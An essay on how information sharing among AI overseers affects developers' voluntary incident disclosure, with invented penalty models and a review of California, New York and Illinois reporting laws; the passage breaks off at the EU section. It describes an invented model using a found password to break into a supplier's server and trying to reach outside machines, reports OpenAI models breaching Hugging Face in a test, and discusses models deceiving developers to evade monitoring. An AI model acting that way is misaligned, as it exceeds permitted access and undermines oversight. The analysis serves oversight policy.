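# How information sharing among overseers changes what AI developers disclose

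## Disclosure, overseers and how a report spreads

Companies that build advanced AI learn things about their systems that outsiders cannot easily see. Governments and independent testers rely on them to share some of this knowledge. Recipients may then pass it on, so a report to one agency can reach other agencies, the courts, competitors and the public. People in aviation, medicine and computer security have long asked whether that prospect makes companies more or less open, and the same question now arises for AI.

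Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks inside a closed network. An engineer reading the logs sees that the model got stuck on one task, found a password in an old file, and used it to enter a parts supplier's server. The model copied what it needed and finished the task. Nothing broke, and the supplier has not contacted the company. The engineer also finds that the model tried to reach outside machines twice the week before, and that a firewall stopped it both times. The company now has to decide whether to tell anyone, and whom. The supplier is the obvious candidate, but the company could also tell a state agency, a federal agency, or an outside group that is testing the same model.

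### What there is to disclose

The entry into the supplier's server is an *incident*, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke through a limit set for it. The two attempts that the firewall stopped are *near misses*, events that could have become incidents but did not, though *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as a kind of incident. The logs are also evidence of a *dangerous capability*, an ability of the model that could cause serious harm if someone misused it or if the model got out of control. A model can have such a capability whether or not anything has happened yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, uses the phrase "capabilities of concern". Its examples in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response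 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) are help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability of a model to act on its own.

The law requires less disclosure than one might expect. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four kinds of event on their common list involve actual harm, and the fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, California said that the event did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The company in the invented case might well have no legal duty to report to the state.

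*Voluntary disclosure* is anything a developer tells an overseer beyond its legal duty, including telling it earlier or more fully than the law requires. It matters because a developer can comply fully with the law and still leave out nearly everything an investigator would want to know. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

### Why overseers depend on developers

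Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would need to know to judge a break-in of this kind: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the model had, how long the company took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. The supplier in the invented case could answer none of these questions from its own records. It might find a strange login, but it would have no way to learn about the two failed attempts or the model behind them, because the public has never used that model.

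AI companies also hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, so California's law relies on them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Government bodies then check the claims, but they can only check claims that somebody has made.

Making disclosure compulsory does not end this dependence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting bad reactions to vaccines is mandatory. Wei and Heim give a clearer example from data breaches. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. The companies could argue that they were within the law, although the encryption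 did not protect the people whose data was stolen.

Overseers depend most on developers' own reports for learning about near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents had resulted in no harm, and another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions. If they do, even roughly, most of the incidents an overseer could learn from leave no victim who might complain.

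### Who the overseers are

An overseer is any body that receives safety information from a developer and can act on it. There are four main kinds:

- A **regulator** enforces rules and can usually penalize those who break them; the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, is one.
- A **security agency** defends computer systems or the country at large, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency does.
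- A **testing institute** is a government body that studies what models can do, such as the UK AI Security Institute.
- An **outside evaluator** is a private organization that tests models, often before release; METR, a nonprofit, is a well-known one.

An overseer's powers affect how freely people talk to it. Wei and Heim found that, across nine safety-critical industries in the United States, regulators generally run the compulsory reporting systems, which are meant to hold companies to account, while bodies without enforcement powers tend to run systems meant for learning. People trust these bodies more because they cannot issue fines. Regulators may also have a reason not to seek reports, if a long list of accidents would make them look bad.

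That trust lasts only as long as the information stays with the overseer the developer gave it to. A company may be willing to describe the supplier break-in to a testing institute but object to a prosecutor reading the same description a month later.

### Five routes

*Onward sharing* means that an overseer passes a report it received to someone else. This happens in several ways, which differ in who reads the report and how well the developer can predict the sharing.

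The most direct is *referral*, in which one agency hands a report to another so that the second can investigate or punish. In the invented case, a state emergency office might send the company's account to the state's attorney general. Referral can be convenient for companies. Wei and Heim explain that the US Coast Guard's National Response Center gives companies a single place to report and then sends each case to the right agency, so that a chemical spill goes to the environmental regulator and a train accident to the railroad regulator. But the company also gives up control over who hears about the incident. Bommasani and colleagues want AI reports to be passed on in this way, to agencies with authority and expertise in the relevant field.

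A *shared database* works more slowly. The first overseer enters the report, and others with access can search for it, perhaps years later and for reasons nobody foresaw when the company wrote it. Access varies widely. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers fill largely from press accounts, is open to anyone. India plans a national database in which reporting would carry no threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

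In a *joint forum*, several organizations agree to exchange information on set terms. The Frontier Model Forum runs one for AI. Six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have piloted sharing under an agreement signed in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. Because the other members are its competitors, a developer worries more about revealing trade secrets than about being punished. The Forum is also exploring how to share with governments, and a forum that included officials would raise both worries.

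In a *public release*, an overseer may publish a whole report, a summary or only totals. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, must report to the legislature each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date. The law calls for anonymized and aggregated information. But only a handful of companies build models of this kind, so a reader who follows the news may be able to guess which one had the incident.

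The last route is a *court order*. Someone who sues the developer may ask a judge to make it hand over its incident reports, along with drafts and internal emails. An official investigator can get much the same result with a subpoena, a formal demand that a court can enforce. California's attorney general served one on OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (October 2026). An overseer's promise of discretion, even if made in good faith, may not bind a judge.

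One report can spread by several of these routes in turn. For example, an agency refers it to a second agency, which sues, the report becomes an exhibit, and a newspaper prints it.

### Two opposed hypotheses

One view is that onward sharing produces a *chilling effect*, a fall in disclosure caused by fear of what others will do with the information. A developer that expects its report to travel beyond a testing institute has to consider not just the institute but every body that could fine it, sue it or copy its work, and the least friendly of these may determine what it discloses. On this view, the company in the invented case would say nothing, or say very little in careful language.

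The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge, and that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if joining a forum can trigger a duty to report to regulators. The Forum represents developers, who would like fewer consequences whether or not the argument is right, but the argument also has independent support. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior. Concern about trade secrets can also limit reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to under-reporting under the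 Biological Weapons Convention, where states feared exposing valuable know-how.

The events of 2026 show that several overseers can take an interest in one developer. Besides the subpoena, OpenAI was reportedly among several AI companies under investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission. California then sued it, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports. Hugging Face had already announced the breach publicly, so these actions are poor evidence that a confidential report leaked from one agency to another. They do show other developers what may follow once an incident is known.

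The opposite view is that sharing encourages disclosure, because it makes an incident harder to keep secret. Suppose the supplier finds the strange login and tells a security agency, while the outside evaluator notices that the model is good at stealing passwords. Each overseer has only part of the evidence, but if they share it, they may work out what happened, and the company will then have to explain why it kept quiet. A developer that expects this has a reason to disclose the incident first. It also cannot count on being the only one who knows. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

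Aviation gives some idea of how much other people can add. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 percent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7 percent of all reports and added detail to another 7 percent that duplicated reports from elsewhere. The high reporting rate may have less to do with sharing than with the fact that these collisions involve no trade secrets and pilots have little reason to hide them.

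Bommasani and colleagues make a related argument that when companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that falls short stands out, which gives the others a reason to keep up. Their argument concerns safety practices, which a company can plan and polish before anyone looks. It is harder for a company to volunteer that it has had an embarrassing break-in.

Each hypothesis could hold for different information. The company has some reason to expect that the break-in will come out, since the supplier has its own logs. Only the company's staff know about the two attempts that the firewall blocked. Overseers who pool their information would therefore press the company to admit the break-in but do nothing to bring out the blocked attempts. If the company fears where a report might go, it can most safely leave those attempts out.

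### Why counting reports does not settle it

It would be convenient to test the two views by counting reports before and after agencies start to share them. The trouble is that the count rises when developers become more candid and also when more things go wrong. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three quantities that a raw count mixes together: how often harmful events happen for a given amount of use, how much use there is, and how likely people are to notice and report an event. As a simplified formula,

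reports = incidents per unit of use × amount of use × share of incidents reported.

The number of reports equals the number of incidents times the share that developers report, and only that share reflects candor. In an invented example, developers have 40 incidents in one year and report 20 of them. The agencies then begin to share information, and the next year they receive 30 reports. Developers may have had 40 incidents again and reported three quarters of them, which would suggest that sharing worked. They may have had 60 and reported half, as before. Or they may have had 100 and reported 30 percent, in which case candor fell sharply even though the number of reports rose by half. A fall in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret, because it could result from safer models or from companies being afraid to report.

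California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also has records of the miles they drive, so an analyst can account for the amount of use by calculating collisions per mile. There is no comparable public figure for a model running inside a developer's own network, where only the developer knows how many tests were run and how risky they were.

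Reporting delays and duplicate entries also make counts harder to interpret. For the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database, the average reporting delay was 170 days, so a count made soon after a rule changes will include many events from before the change. Sharing can also inflate the total if two agencies each log the same break-in and nobody matches the entries. In addition, a report is only somebody's account of an event. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American program that NASA runs, has received more than two million reports since 1975, but NASA does not verify or validate them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The total shows that people in aviation are willing to use the system, but not how many dangerous events occurred or what share of them people did not report.

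The rules on paper are also weak evidence of whether sharing has made developers more candid. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether an official reporting channel exists, whether it covers near misses and whether institutions have formal arrangements for passing reports on. A government could meet all of these and receive almost nothing of value through the channel. Measuring candor requires estimating how many incidents developers did not report, using evidence from outside the reports themselves.

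## When it pays a developer to disclose

The number of reports is a poor guide to candor, but we can work out what a developer would do if it only compared the consequences of reporting an incident with those of keeping quiet. The comparison depends on how likely overseers are to find out anyway, how heavily they punish, and where a report goes after the first overseer receives it. A small model with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

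### Two overseers and a hidden incident

In this example, a developer has had an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Overseer A has a 30 percent chance of finding it without help and would impose a penalty of $10 million. Overseer B has a 10 percent chance and would impose $40 million. A waives its penalty if the developer reports itself, but B initially does not. The two overseers search independently, and the developer cares only about its average penalty.

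If the overseers share nothing, a silent developer runs both risks separately:

0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 7

Reporting to A removes A's penalty and leaves B with its 10 percent chance:

0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4

The developer reports, because that saves it 3.

Now suppose the overseers share everything they learn. A silent developer escapes only if both of them miss the incident, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Otherwise one finds it and tells the other, and the developer pays both penalties:

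(1 − 0.63) × (10 + 40) = 0.37 × 50 = 18.5

A report to A now reaches B for certain, so disclosure costs the whole of B's penalty, 40. The developer stays silent.

Sharing has more than doubled the developer's loss from staying silent, as its supporters hope. It has also increased the loss from disclosing tenfold, because overseer B no longer has to find anything itself.

Even a small chance that its report will be shared can keep a developer from disclosing. Suppose each overseer passes on what it learns with some probability. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, the developer's loss rises linearly from 7 to 18.5 if it stays silent and from 4 to 40 if it discloses. The two losses are equal at a probability of about 0.12, so with these numbers a one-in-eight chance of onward sharing is enough to keep the developer silent. An overseer that is vague about its sharing policy may therefore lose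 reports it would never have passed on.

### What would bring the report back

B could give *credit*, a reduced penalty for a developer that reports itself. If B imposes 20 percent of its usual penalty, a developer that discloses faces 0.2 × 40 = 8, well below the 18.5 it faces by staying silent. If B imposes more than 18.5 ÷ 40, or about 46 percent, the developer is again better off saying nothing.

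Harsher penalties or better detection could also make disclosure worthwhile, but the increases would have to be large. If B gives no credit, the combined penalty for a hidden incident would have to rise from 50 to about 108 (40 ÷ 0.37) before the developer expected to lose as much by staying silent as by disclosing. Alternatively, the overseers' joint chance of finding the incident would have to rise from 37 to 80 percent.

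A *use limit* is a rule that lets an agency see a report but restricts how the agency may use it. Suppose the overseers still share what they discover themselves, but B may not punish a developer based on a self-report. B can then penalize the developer only if it finds the incident on its own, so the developer's expected loss from disclosing is 0.1 × 40 = 4. The expected loss from staying silent remains 18.5, because the overseers still pool their own discoveries. Of all these arrangements, the use limit gives the developer the strongest reason to report.

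The figure of 4 holds only if A does not rediscover the incident and then give B its own findings. If A kept its 30 percent chance of doing that, the expected loss from disclosure would be 0.37 × 40 = 14.8, and most of the advantage of disclosing would be gone. If A could follow the leads in the report and label the result its own discovery, B would nearly always find out, and the expected loss would return almost to 40.

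Developers need much more credit to disclose well-hidden events. Suppose one overseer has a 3 percent chance of finding the two attempts that the firewall blocked in the earlier example, and the other has a 1 percent chance. Together they have about a 4 percent chance, so the developer's expected penalty for staying silent is about 2. B would have to waive 95 percent of its penalty to get a report. If both overseers reduced their penalties for near misses by the same proportion, that percentage would not change.

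### What the model leaves out

The developer in the model worries only about penalties, but a real developer also has a reputation to protect. It is hard to say in general whether that makes disclosure more or less likely. Customers may leave when they hear about an incident, but they may be angrier if they learn later that the company hid it.

Reporting can also bring help, since a security agency might know how to close the hole or which other companies have it. With full sharing and no credit, disclosure leaves the developer 21.5 worse off than silence, so the help would have to be worth at least that much to the developer. The public may gain from an early report even when the developer does not.

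Competition can also discourage disclosure. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has checkable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. Defenders who read the warning can protect themselves. But a competitor who reads it may infer that the lab is ahead, since advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often, and speed up its own research. Labs that really are ahead lose the most when competitors speed up, so they withhold warnings more often.

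This example uses Ding's formulas. Suppose 60 percent of labs with such evidence are ahead, and these labs lose 6 if a rival pursues them, while other labs lose only 2. The rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that the lab is ahead. A warning is worth 4.6 to any lab, before subtracting the cost of preparing it, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. Leading labs then publish 8 percent of the time and the others 18 percent, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a government reward raises the value of a warning to 6.9, the publication rates rise to 12 and 27 percent, but the rival speeds up after three quarters of warnings.

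Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement let defenders prepare, and it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, so for now the argument rests mostly on theory. The argument applies to reports that reach rivals, through a joint forum or a public release, and much less to a report that stays with one regulator.

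The model also has a single wrongdoer, unlike Choi and Gerlach's model of cartels that face several competition authorities, where each cartel member must worry that another will confess first.

### Pricing a confession

Credit for disclosing an incident gives a developer less reason to prevent one, because it expects to pay 8 instead of 18.5 if an incident occurs. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how an authority can reward self-reporting without weakening the incentive to prevent harm.

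In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, an authority examines people with probability *p* and fines those who have done harm an amount *s*. A wrongdoer who keeps quiet expects to pay *p* × *s*. The authority offers a smaller fine, *r*, to anyone who confesses, and people confess as long as *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, the expected fine for causing harm is unchanged, so just as many people refrain from it. But the authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine those who confess. The discount is *s* × (1 − *p*), so it should be large when detection is unlikely. Kaplow and Shavell would therefore give a larger reduction to someone who confesses while the police have little evidence than to someone who waits until they have plenty.

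Overseer A is more lenient than this rule requires. Without sharing, A could impose a penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3 on a self-reporter and still get the report. With full sharing, the rule applies to the developer's total penalty across overseers, which should come to 18.5. Since A imposes no penalty, B could impose the full 18.5, which is the same 46 percent break-even as before.

| Arrangement | Cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | What the incident costs the developer |
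|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Full sharing, no credit from B | 18.5 | 40 | 18.5 |
| Full sharing, B charges 20 percent | 18.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Overseers share their own findings, B may not punish on a self-report | 18.5 | 4 | 4 |

The last column shows the developer's incentive to avoid incidents, assuming it picks the cheaper option. The use limit looks weak by that measure, but A can make up much of the difference by dropping its leniency, which it no longer needs to get the report once B cannot punish the developer based on it. If A imposed the full penalty of 10 on self-reporters, disclosure would cost 14, which is still less than 18.5.

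If B gives no credit, though, A cannot make up for it, because A has already waived everything it could charge. A would have to pay the developer 21.5 to report. Kaplow and Shavell's model does not allow such rewards, which they note are contrary to actual practice. So B has to change its policy, or a law has to make it do so.

Kaplow and Shavell thought that the discounts offered in practice were often too small to get people to confess. They also say that people stay silent because they misjudge their chances of being caught, do not realize that they committed an offense, or know that their own offense is unlikely to be detected. A developer knows far better than any overseer how well hidden an incident is, so a single published discount set for the average case will mostly attract reports of incidents that might have come out anyway.

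In their model, confession is valuable mainly because it saves on enforcement. Only a footnote mentions that early word of a toxic spill can help limit the damage. For AI overseers, that may be the main benefit. An overseer that can use a report to prevent the next incident has reason to set the penalty for self-reported incidents below *p* × *s*, even though this weakens deterrence somewhat.

### Speaking to two audiences

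A developer that decides to report an incident can still describe it as alarming or as routine, and an overseer may have no way to check. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot verify, and examines what happens when a second listener joins.

Suppose only the developer knows whether an incident was serious or minor. If a testing institute believes a truthful report of a serious incident, the developer gains 3 because the institute helps. If it believes a truthful report of a minor one, the developer gains 1 because nobody wastes its time. The developer therefore has no reason to lie to the institute in private. With a prosecutor, the developer loses 8 by truthfully reporting a serious incident and gains 2 by truthfully reporting a minor one. When both receive the same report, honesty about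 a serious incident gives the developer 3 − 8 = −5. The developer will call every incident minor, and the institute, which understands this incentive, will learn nothing from the description.

Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. The opposite would happen if the institute's help were worth 10. Honesty about a serious incident would then be worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the developer would tell the truth to both the institute and the prosecutor, even though it would never have been honest with the prosecutor in private.

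A speaker may be honest with two listeners together when it would not be honest with either alone. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants bond raters to think it is thriving and its union to think it is struggling. Neither should believe what the firm says in private, but a lie that helps the firm with one would hurt it with the other, so what it tells both together may be true. An AI developer could face the same situation if it wants a defense agency to think its model is very good at hacking and a regulator to think the model is harmless.

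The general idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested such a game in the laboratory and found clear evidence that adding an audience changed communication between the sender and the first receiver. However, a laboratory game is very different from disclosure by a company with lawyers, and the direction of the effect depends on the stakes. For incident reports, the theory bears mainly on judgments, such as how serious the event was and whether it could happen again, because overseers can check facts recorded in a server log.

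### Silence as a signal

According to an old argument, companies will volunteer every fact that an overseer can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If a box is labeled "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should assume that the box is empty. Any seller whose box is not empty therefore gains by disclosing how many apples it holds.

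Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for what he calls persuasion games, and gives a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. The listener's best policy is "extreme skepticism", or treating anything withheld as very unfavorable. An overseer following this policy would treat a silent developer as though it had suffered the worst possible incident, so any developer with a milder one would report it quickly.

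Regulators do not get this much candor, and the argument's conditions help explain why. Grossman assumes that disclosure is free and says that the result fails when disclosure is costly; in the two-overseer model, disclosure can cost 40. Milgrom's version requires that the listener can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Buyers also know that there is a box, whereas an overseer usually does not know whether there has been an incident.

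*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) covers cases where investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Investors then cannot assume that every silent manager has the worst news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for those with nothing to disclose.

An example shows how much hiding this allows. Out of 100 developers, 75 have tested their models for a dangerous capability and 25 have not. True danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an overseer restricts a developer more heavily the more dangerous it believes the model to be. In equilibrium, the 50 tested developers with scores below about 67 publish them, and the 25 with higher scores don't. Of the 50 silent developers, half are untested, with an average score of 50, and half are hiding scores that average 83. The overseer can't tell them apart, so it treats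 them all as though they scored about 67. A developer whose model scored 95 therefore faces lighter restrictions than it would if it published its score.

If only one developer in the hundred were untested, the cutoff would rise to about 91, and very few bad results would stay hidden. Onward sharing can help here without exposing anyone's results. If an outside evaluator told other overseers only that a developer had run a certain test, that developer could no longer pass as untested.

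Discoveries by outsiders can have a similar effect. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news on their own. Managers who had kept quiet may then disclose what they know to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. Overseers who pool their findings could prompt developers to disclose in the same way.

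When firms face heavy penalties for concealing problems, outsiders can take silence as a good sign rather than a bad one. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model firms that risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose bad news, and find that this risk leads them to disclose less good news. But silence is only reassuring if concealment is likely to be discovered, which is doubtful for an AI company's internal tests. Grossman also warned that sellers who fear lawsuits over nondisclosure will disclose so much that buyers struggle to find what matters.

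### Choosing not to test

In the example with 100 developers it was simply given who had tested. In reality a developer can decide not to look.

A developer that can safely hide bad results has no reason to avoid testing. It can publish good scores and hide bad ones, and the overseer will on average treat it as though it scored about 44, which is better than the 67 it gives a developer that never tests. This advantage disappears if bad results come out anyway, perhaps because the law requires developers to report whatever they find. Tested developers then show their true scores, which average 50. The overseer also gives 50 to developers that stay silent, since their silence now shows only that they haven't tested. The developer has paid for a test and gained nothing. A rule that requires developers to report results but not to test can therefore discourage testing. An overseer can counter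 this by assuming that anyone who skipped the test had a reason to.

Ignorance may also reduce the penalty. Suppose overseers A and B, with full sharing, halve their penalties for a developer that honestly did not know about a dangerous capability. A developer that has not tested a model with such a capability has an expected penalty of 0.37 × 25 = 9.25. If B gives no credit for self-reporting, a developer that has tested the model and knows has an expected penalty of 18.5, which is 9.25 higher. If B charges self-reporters only 20 percent of its usual penalty, the informed developer discloses and its penalty falls to 8, or to 4 with the use limit. Both are below 9.25, so protecting self-reports also makes it safer for developers to test their models.

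The margin is small, however. If one test in five reveals a dangerous capability, B's credit saves the developer an average of 0.25 per test and the use limit saves it 1.05. A test that delays a launch can easily lose the developer more than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But testing also lets a developer fix the problems it finds before anyone gets hurt. This calculation leaves out that benefit, which may be the best reason to test.

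Companies in other fields do avoid creating such knowledge, or at least avoid writing it down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that where nobody requires documentation, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger, since an engineer's email to a supervisor can become evidence against the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that cyber insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that they bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. None of this shows how often AI developers skip a test for fear of the result, which would be hard to find out because skipped tests leave no record.

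One remedy is to require developers to run the tests and keep the records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points to nuclear energy, where governance frameworks prevent the "strategic overlooking" of risks. Skepticism can also help. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) models a sender who investigates in secret and has limited scope to misreport. In this model, a sufficiently skeptical receiver learns everything the sender has discovered, but nothing about what the sender chose not to investigate.

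A testing requirement also has to name the tests. Some respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, said that researchers may be able to detect a capability they already suspect, but that unexpected ones are much harder to identify. An overseer can check that a developer ran every test on a list, but it is much harder to show that the developer should have tested for something else.

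## Where AI incident reports go under current rules

In the example with two overseers, the developer knew how likely its report was to be shared. A real AI company has to estimate that from three American state laws, the EU's AI Act and two federal requests that carry no penalty. Most of these rules date from 2025 or 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice.

### California

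California's law, usually called SB 53, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the bill defines four kinds:

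- Someone gets into, alters or steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behavior don't count.

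A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

These thresholds are high. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody got hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable. The company whose model broke into the supplier's server does not have to report the break-in to California either, because the damage was small, nobody was injured, and nothing in the logs suggests that the model deceived its developer.

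If an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but the reporting section does not require it to. The developer can also keep the statement very short, though the bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

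When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The bill does not make clear whether the developer must also send the ordinary report to the Office of Emergency Services.

According to the text that CounselStack reproduces, either the Office of Emergency Services or the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They may also share reports from the developer's own employees. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but they do not have to consider whether sharing will discourage developers from reporting future incidents. The section also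 does not require them to ask the developer, notify it, or restrict what the recipient does with the report.

A developer therefore has to guess how widely its report will be shared. In the earlier example, a one-in-eight chance of onward sharing was enough to keep the developer silent, and a company could not tell from SB 53 whether its own chance was higher or lower.

Like the Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general, who enforces the law, can forward incident reports, so a developer has reason to assume that the attorney general will see what it tells the office. The office might otherwise be easier to talk to, because it does not impose fines. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks, so a candid account of an incident could become evidence that a developer broke its framework.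 Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face these fines.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't get one through a records request. But the exemption covers only a report "of a critical safety incident" submitted to the Office of Emergency Services. An urgent report that goes straight to the police does not clearly fit that wording, and the police would have to rely on another exemption to withhold it. A voluntary report about a lesser event, such as the supplier break-in, may not fit either. If so, a developer would get less protection for a voluntary report than for a required one. Once a report reaches a federal agency, that agency's copy falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information.

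SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets officials pass on incident reports does not mention them. A developer that wants to tell California about a dangerous capability therefore has some reason to put it in a summary rather than an incident report, because officials are less likely to share the summary.

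### Replacing the state's report with a federal one

California may also accept a federal reporting system in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard, and meets it, counts as complying with the state's reporting section. Failing to meet that standard after making the declaration violates California law.

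Voluntary federal guidance could gain legal force if its reporting standards are strict enough and California designates it. A developer could still ignore the guidance without breaking any federal law, but once it had told California that it would follow the guidance, it could face a state penalty for not doing so.

The federal standard does not have to require a report to California. A developer that chose this option might report only to the federal government, leaving California officials with no report to share. The incident might also be missing from the state's annual summary, which covers only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. A company worried about its report being shared further would benefit from having one fewer recipient if it trusts the federal government more than California.

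### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it aligned some key definitions with California's. The law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, lists the same four items for a New York incident report that California asks for.

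The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the version Hochul signed in December 2025, says that the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If engineers see strange logs on March 1 and conclude on March 10 that the model caused an injury, the New York report is due on March 13. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, so the report there could be due on March 16 or March 25, depending on which day counts as the discovery. A company that doesn't want to report has a reason to investigate slowly in both states.

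New York's RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and IRMI notes that private citizens cannot sue over a violation. Someone injured in an AI incident could still sue under other laws and ask the court for the incident report.

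New York's reports go to a financial regulator, which is used to supervising companies and writing rules for them, while California's go to an emergency office that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes. Wei and Heim found that people confide more readily in bodies that can't punish them, which suggests that developers will tell New York less than they tell California if they have a choice. But the attorney general can enforce the law in both states, so the difference may be small.

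Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and uses the same list of critical safety incidents. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor who looks at a company's incident records may find events the company never reported, which makes it riskier not to report them.

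### The European Union

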